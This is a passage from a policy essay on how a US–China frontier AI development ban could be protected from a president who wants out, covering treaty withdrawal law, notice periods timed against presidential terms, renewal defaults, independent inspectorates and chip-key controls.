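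Kupor's argument has some merit here, since a president who wanted to uphold the ban might need to remove officials who were undermining it. But making officials easier to dismiss would also help a president who opposed the ban, and one such president may be enough to end it. It would be safer to give inspectors strong job protection and keep them separate from the agencies that would use the forbidden systems.

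### Leaving a treaty without Congress

An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty, but the Constitution has no rule about ending one. In practice, presidents end treaties on their own. When Carter gave notice that he was ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who was right. Four justices thought that courts should stay out of the question, and another thought the case premature because Congress had not formally opposed the president.

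In December 2023, Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No president has tested the law, and lawyers disagree about whether it is constitutional. A similar law for an AI ban would give a court a clearer conflict to resolve than in 1979, because Congress would have opposed the exit in advance. It could also deter a president who wanted to avoid a long legal fight, although a case might take longer than building the forbidden system.

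The American exit from the Open Skies Treaty is a discouraging precedent. In December 2019, Congress required the government to inform it 120 days before giving formal notice to leave. The Trump administration gave that notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. The treaty's own notice period was six months, so the United States left in November, after Trump had lost the election but before Biden took office.

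An AI ban would probably also need an ordinary American law to stop private companies from training forbidden models. To repeal that law, a president would need the approval of both houses of Congress, which under current Senate rules usually means the support of 60 of 100 senators. No president's party has held that many seats since early 2010, although a simple majority of senators could change those rules.

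A president could instead leave the law in place but not enforce it. Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump told officials not to enforce it for about a year while he arranged a sale. Apple and Google still kept the app out of their American stores for almost a month, until the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be prosecuted.

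Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges and a presidential term lasts four, so a company that trained a forbidden model with one president's approval could face charges under the next. Companies expect to exist after the president leaves, so this risk can deter them even if the president is not thinking beyond the current term. The president could weaken this deterrent by issuing pardons, and it would not stop a secret government programme.

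Laws also last longer when repealing them would hurt many voters. Sprinz and Tørstad describe how the Dutch parliament kept a subsidy for solar panels in 2023, even though the panels had become cheaper, because so many households had already invested in them. An AI ban might get similar support from people whose jobs general AI would replace and from firms that sell narrow AI tools.

None of these legal obstacles would reassure the United States about China. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress formally decides whether to end important treaties, but it does not act against the party leadership. A law that restricted only the American president could also make it harder to win support for the ban in Washington.

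### How notice periods fit into a leader's term

A notice period is part of the treaty, so it applies to both countries. In the basic game, lawful exit is worse than staying, because a country gets R during the notice period but only P afterwards, since the other side can prepare to race as soon as the ban ends. A leader would therefore give notice only if they preferred an open race to the ban. Getting the prize T would require cheating in secret.

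*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) compares the exit terms of earlier treaties and proposes terms for an AI agreement. The last column below shows how much of a four-year term the notice period covers. A president who gives notice with less than that much of the term left will leave office before the exit takes effect, unless re-elected.

| Agreement | Notice required | Part of a four-year term covered |
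|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention; New START, on nuclear missiles | 3 months | 6% |
| Finke's proposal for frontier AI | 4 months | 8% |
| START; 1972 treaty on missile defences | 6 months | 13% |
| Paris Agreement; treaty banning nuclear weapons | 12 months | 25% |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | 50% |

Finke bases the four months on how quickly a country could build a large data centre, which has taken about four months at the fastest so far. If a state outside the agreement began to catch up, members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Finke's proposed period is shorter than most in a set of 86 international agreements, ranking at the 28th percentile. It would still prevent a defeated president from taking the country out of the ban before the inauguration, which comes only eleven weeks after the election.

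A longer notice period can keep a country in an agreement if a leader gives notice late enough in a term. The United States gave one year's notice in July 2020 that it would leave the World Health Organization. Biden cancelled the notice on his first day in office, in January 2021, almost six months before it would have taken effect. Trump gave notice again on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and the United States left a year later, with three years of his term remaining.

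The Paris Agreement had a stronger restriction at first. No country could give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect in November 2016, and the notice then lasted another year. Trump therefore could not formally leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost, and the United States was outside the agreement for only three and a half months. But he had stopped carrying out much of American climate policy long before the formal exit. The initial restriction had also expired by his second term, so he only had to give one year's notice.

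To outlast any hostile president, an AI ban would need a notice period of at least four years, or eight if the president might be re-elected. Finke warns that an agreement that restricts sovereignty too much makes violations more likely. If the wait were four years, a leader who would have left openly with a year's notice might instead cheat in secret, which is more dangerous.

A long notice period also does not guarantee that a government will reconsider. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. By the time the treaty expired, Japan was designing the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built.

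### A twelve-month notice that runs past an election

Suppose that a full pause began in January 2035, as in Plan A, and that the American president believes the United States would win an open race. The president gives notice of withdrawal on 1 May 2036. The election is on 4 November, and the next term begins on 20 January 2037. The table shows how many months of unrestricted AI development the president can expect to oversee, assuming an even chance of re-election if the president is allowed to stand again.

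| Notice period | Exit takes effect | Term-limited president | President who can stand again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 May 2036 | 8.6 months | 32.6 months |
| 4 months | 1 September 2036 | 4.6 months | 28.6 months |
| 12 months | 1 May 2037 | 0 | 22.3 months |
| 24 months | 1 May 2038 | 0 | 16.3 months |

Suppose the political damage to the term-limited president from leaving the ban equals the benefit of four months of unrestricted development. That president will leave under a four-month notice period but not under a twelve-month one, while the president who can stand again will leave in every case. Notice therefore works best against a last-term president, whom voters can no longer punish.

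A president who cares about what happens after leaving office might give notice anyway. With a twelve-month notice period, the next president would have a little over three months to cancel it, so the ban would have about a 50% chance of surviving if the next president were as likely to support it as not. With a four-month period, a new president who wanted the ban would take office more than four months after the race had started.

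A long notice period meant to outlast a president could also give a rival enough time to break the ban. In Gan's main example, a secret programme that starts more than a year into the pause needs less than nine months to catch up with the leading country. China could begin one on the day it received the American twelve-month notice and catch up before the notice expired. To reduce this risk, the treaty would need to maintain inspections until the last day, and perhaps increase them. It could also let China give its own notice at once, to expire on the same date, and let both countries cancel without penalty.

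By contrast, a newly elected president who gave notice on 20 January 2037 would still have three years left in office when the twelve-month notice period ended. The notice period can prevent a sudden exit at the end of a presidency, but it only briefly delays a president elected to end the ban.

### Review dates and the default outcome

Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harmful social changes. If the governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier only because of extraordinary events, and would have to give four months' notice.

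If the two countries signed such an agreement in mid-2029, it would come up for review in mid-2034. The American president would then be either the one who signed it, now in a final term, or a successor. A two-year extension would end in mid-2036, a few months before an election. Sprinz and Tørstad cite research by DiLorenzo and Stone showing that democratic leaders with binding term limits sign fewer environmental agreements. If the same applies to renewals, a re-elected president might be less likely to renew the agreement in 2034.

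New START shows how much a treaty's expiry date can matter. It was due to expire in February 2021, sixteen days after Biden's inauguration. Trump and Russia had not agreed on an extension, but Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years, two days before the deadline. If it had expired a month earlier, Biden would have had to negotiate a new treaty.

The default outcome matters even more over several decades. Under Finke's terms, the agreement ends unless the governments act to continue it. Finke proposes only one two-year extension, but if governments kept renewing for two years at a time, a thirty-year ban would need thirteen renewals. If each renewal had a 95% chance of success, the ban would have about a 51% chance of lasting that long. If the ban instead continued until both governments agreed to relax it, a leader who wanted a change would need the other government's consent.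 Governments might be less willing to sign such a ban, since neither could be sure of a way out.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined. Under international law, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the other parties agree, though a fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Omitting the clause would therefore prevent a leader from lawfully withdrawing during their term, but it would do little to restrict one who was willing to break the ban.

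### Why an AI inspectorate is harder to protect than a central bank

Governments have solved a similar problem with impatient leaders by giving independent central banks control of interest rates. A government that sets rates itself may promise low inflation and then cut rates before an election. Federal Reserve governors can serve fourteen-year terms, longer than any president, so they have less reason to cut rates to help the next campaign. An independent AI authority could likewise decide whether to approve a training run or relax the ban.

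Sprinz and Tørstad find that governments rarely delegate climate policy in this way. Even the European Union has never created an autonomous regulator for climate or the environment. They conclude that researchers still know too little about which institutions can bind future governments and when those institutions can survive attempts to reverse them.

A central bank has advantages that an AI inspectorate would lack. It sets interest rates itself, whereas inspectors can only report that a government has built a forbidden system. If a president interferes with the bank, investors may demand higher interest within days, so the president faces some of the consequences while still in office. A president who interfered with AI inspectors might face no consequences until China responded.

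Legal independence may not last either. At a hearing in late 2025, the Supreme Court's conservative majority seemed open to overturning a 90-year-old precedent that limits the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, according to WXXI News. An international body would be outside the president's direct control, but Scher and colleagues would put an executive council led by the United States and China in charge of the whole agreement, so the two countries' leaders could still agree to weaken it. Finke's new organisation would only propose conditions, which would need the governments' acceptance.

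Finke also describes proposals for more direct control, in which two countries would hold digital keys to each other's AI chips and either could halt the other's development by withholding its key. A breach could bring an immediate response, so even a president with a year left would have little to gain from breaking the agreement. Finke does not assume that this technology will be available, and a government that has the chips might find a way around the locks. Both countries might also refuse to give their main rival the power to shut down their data centres.
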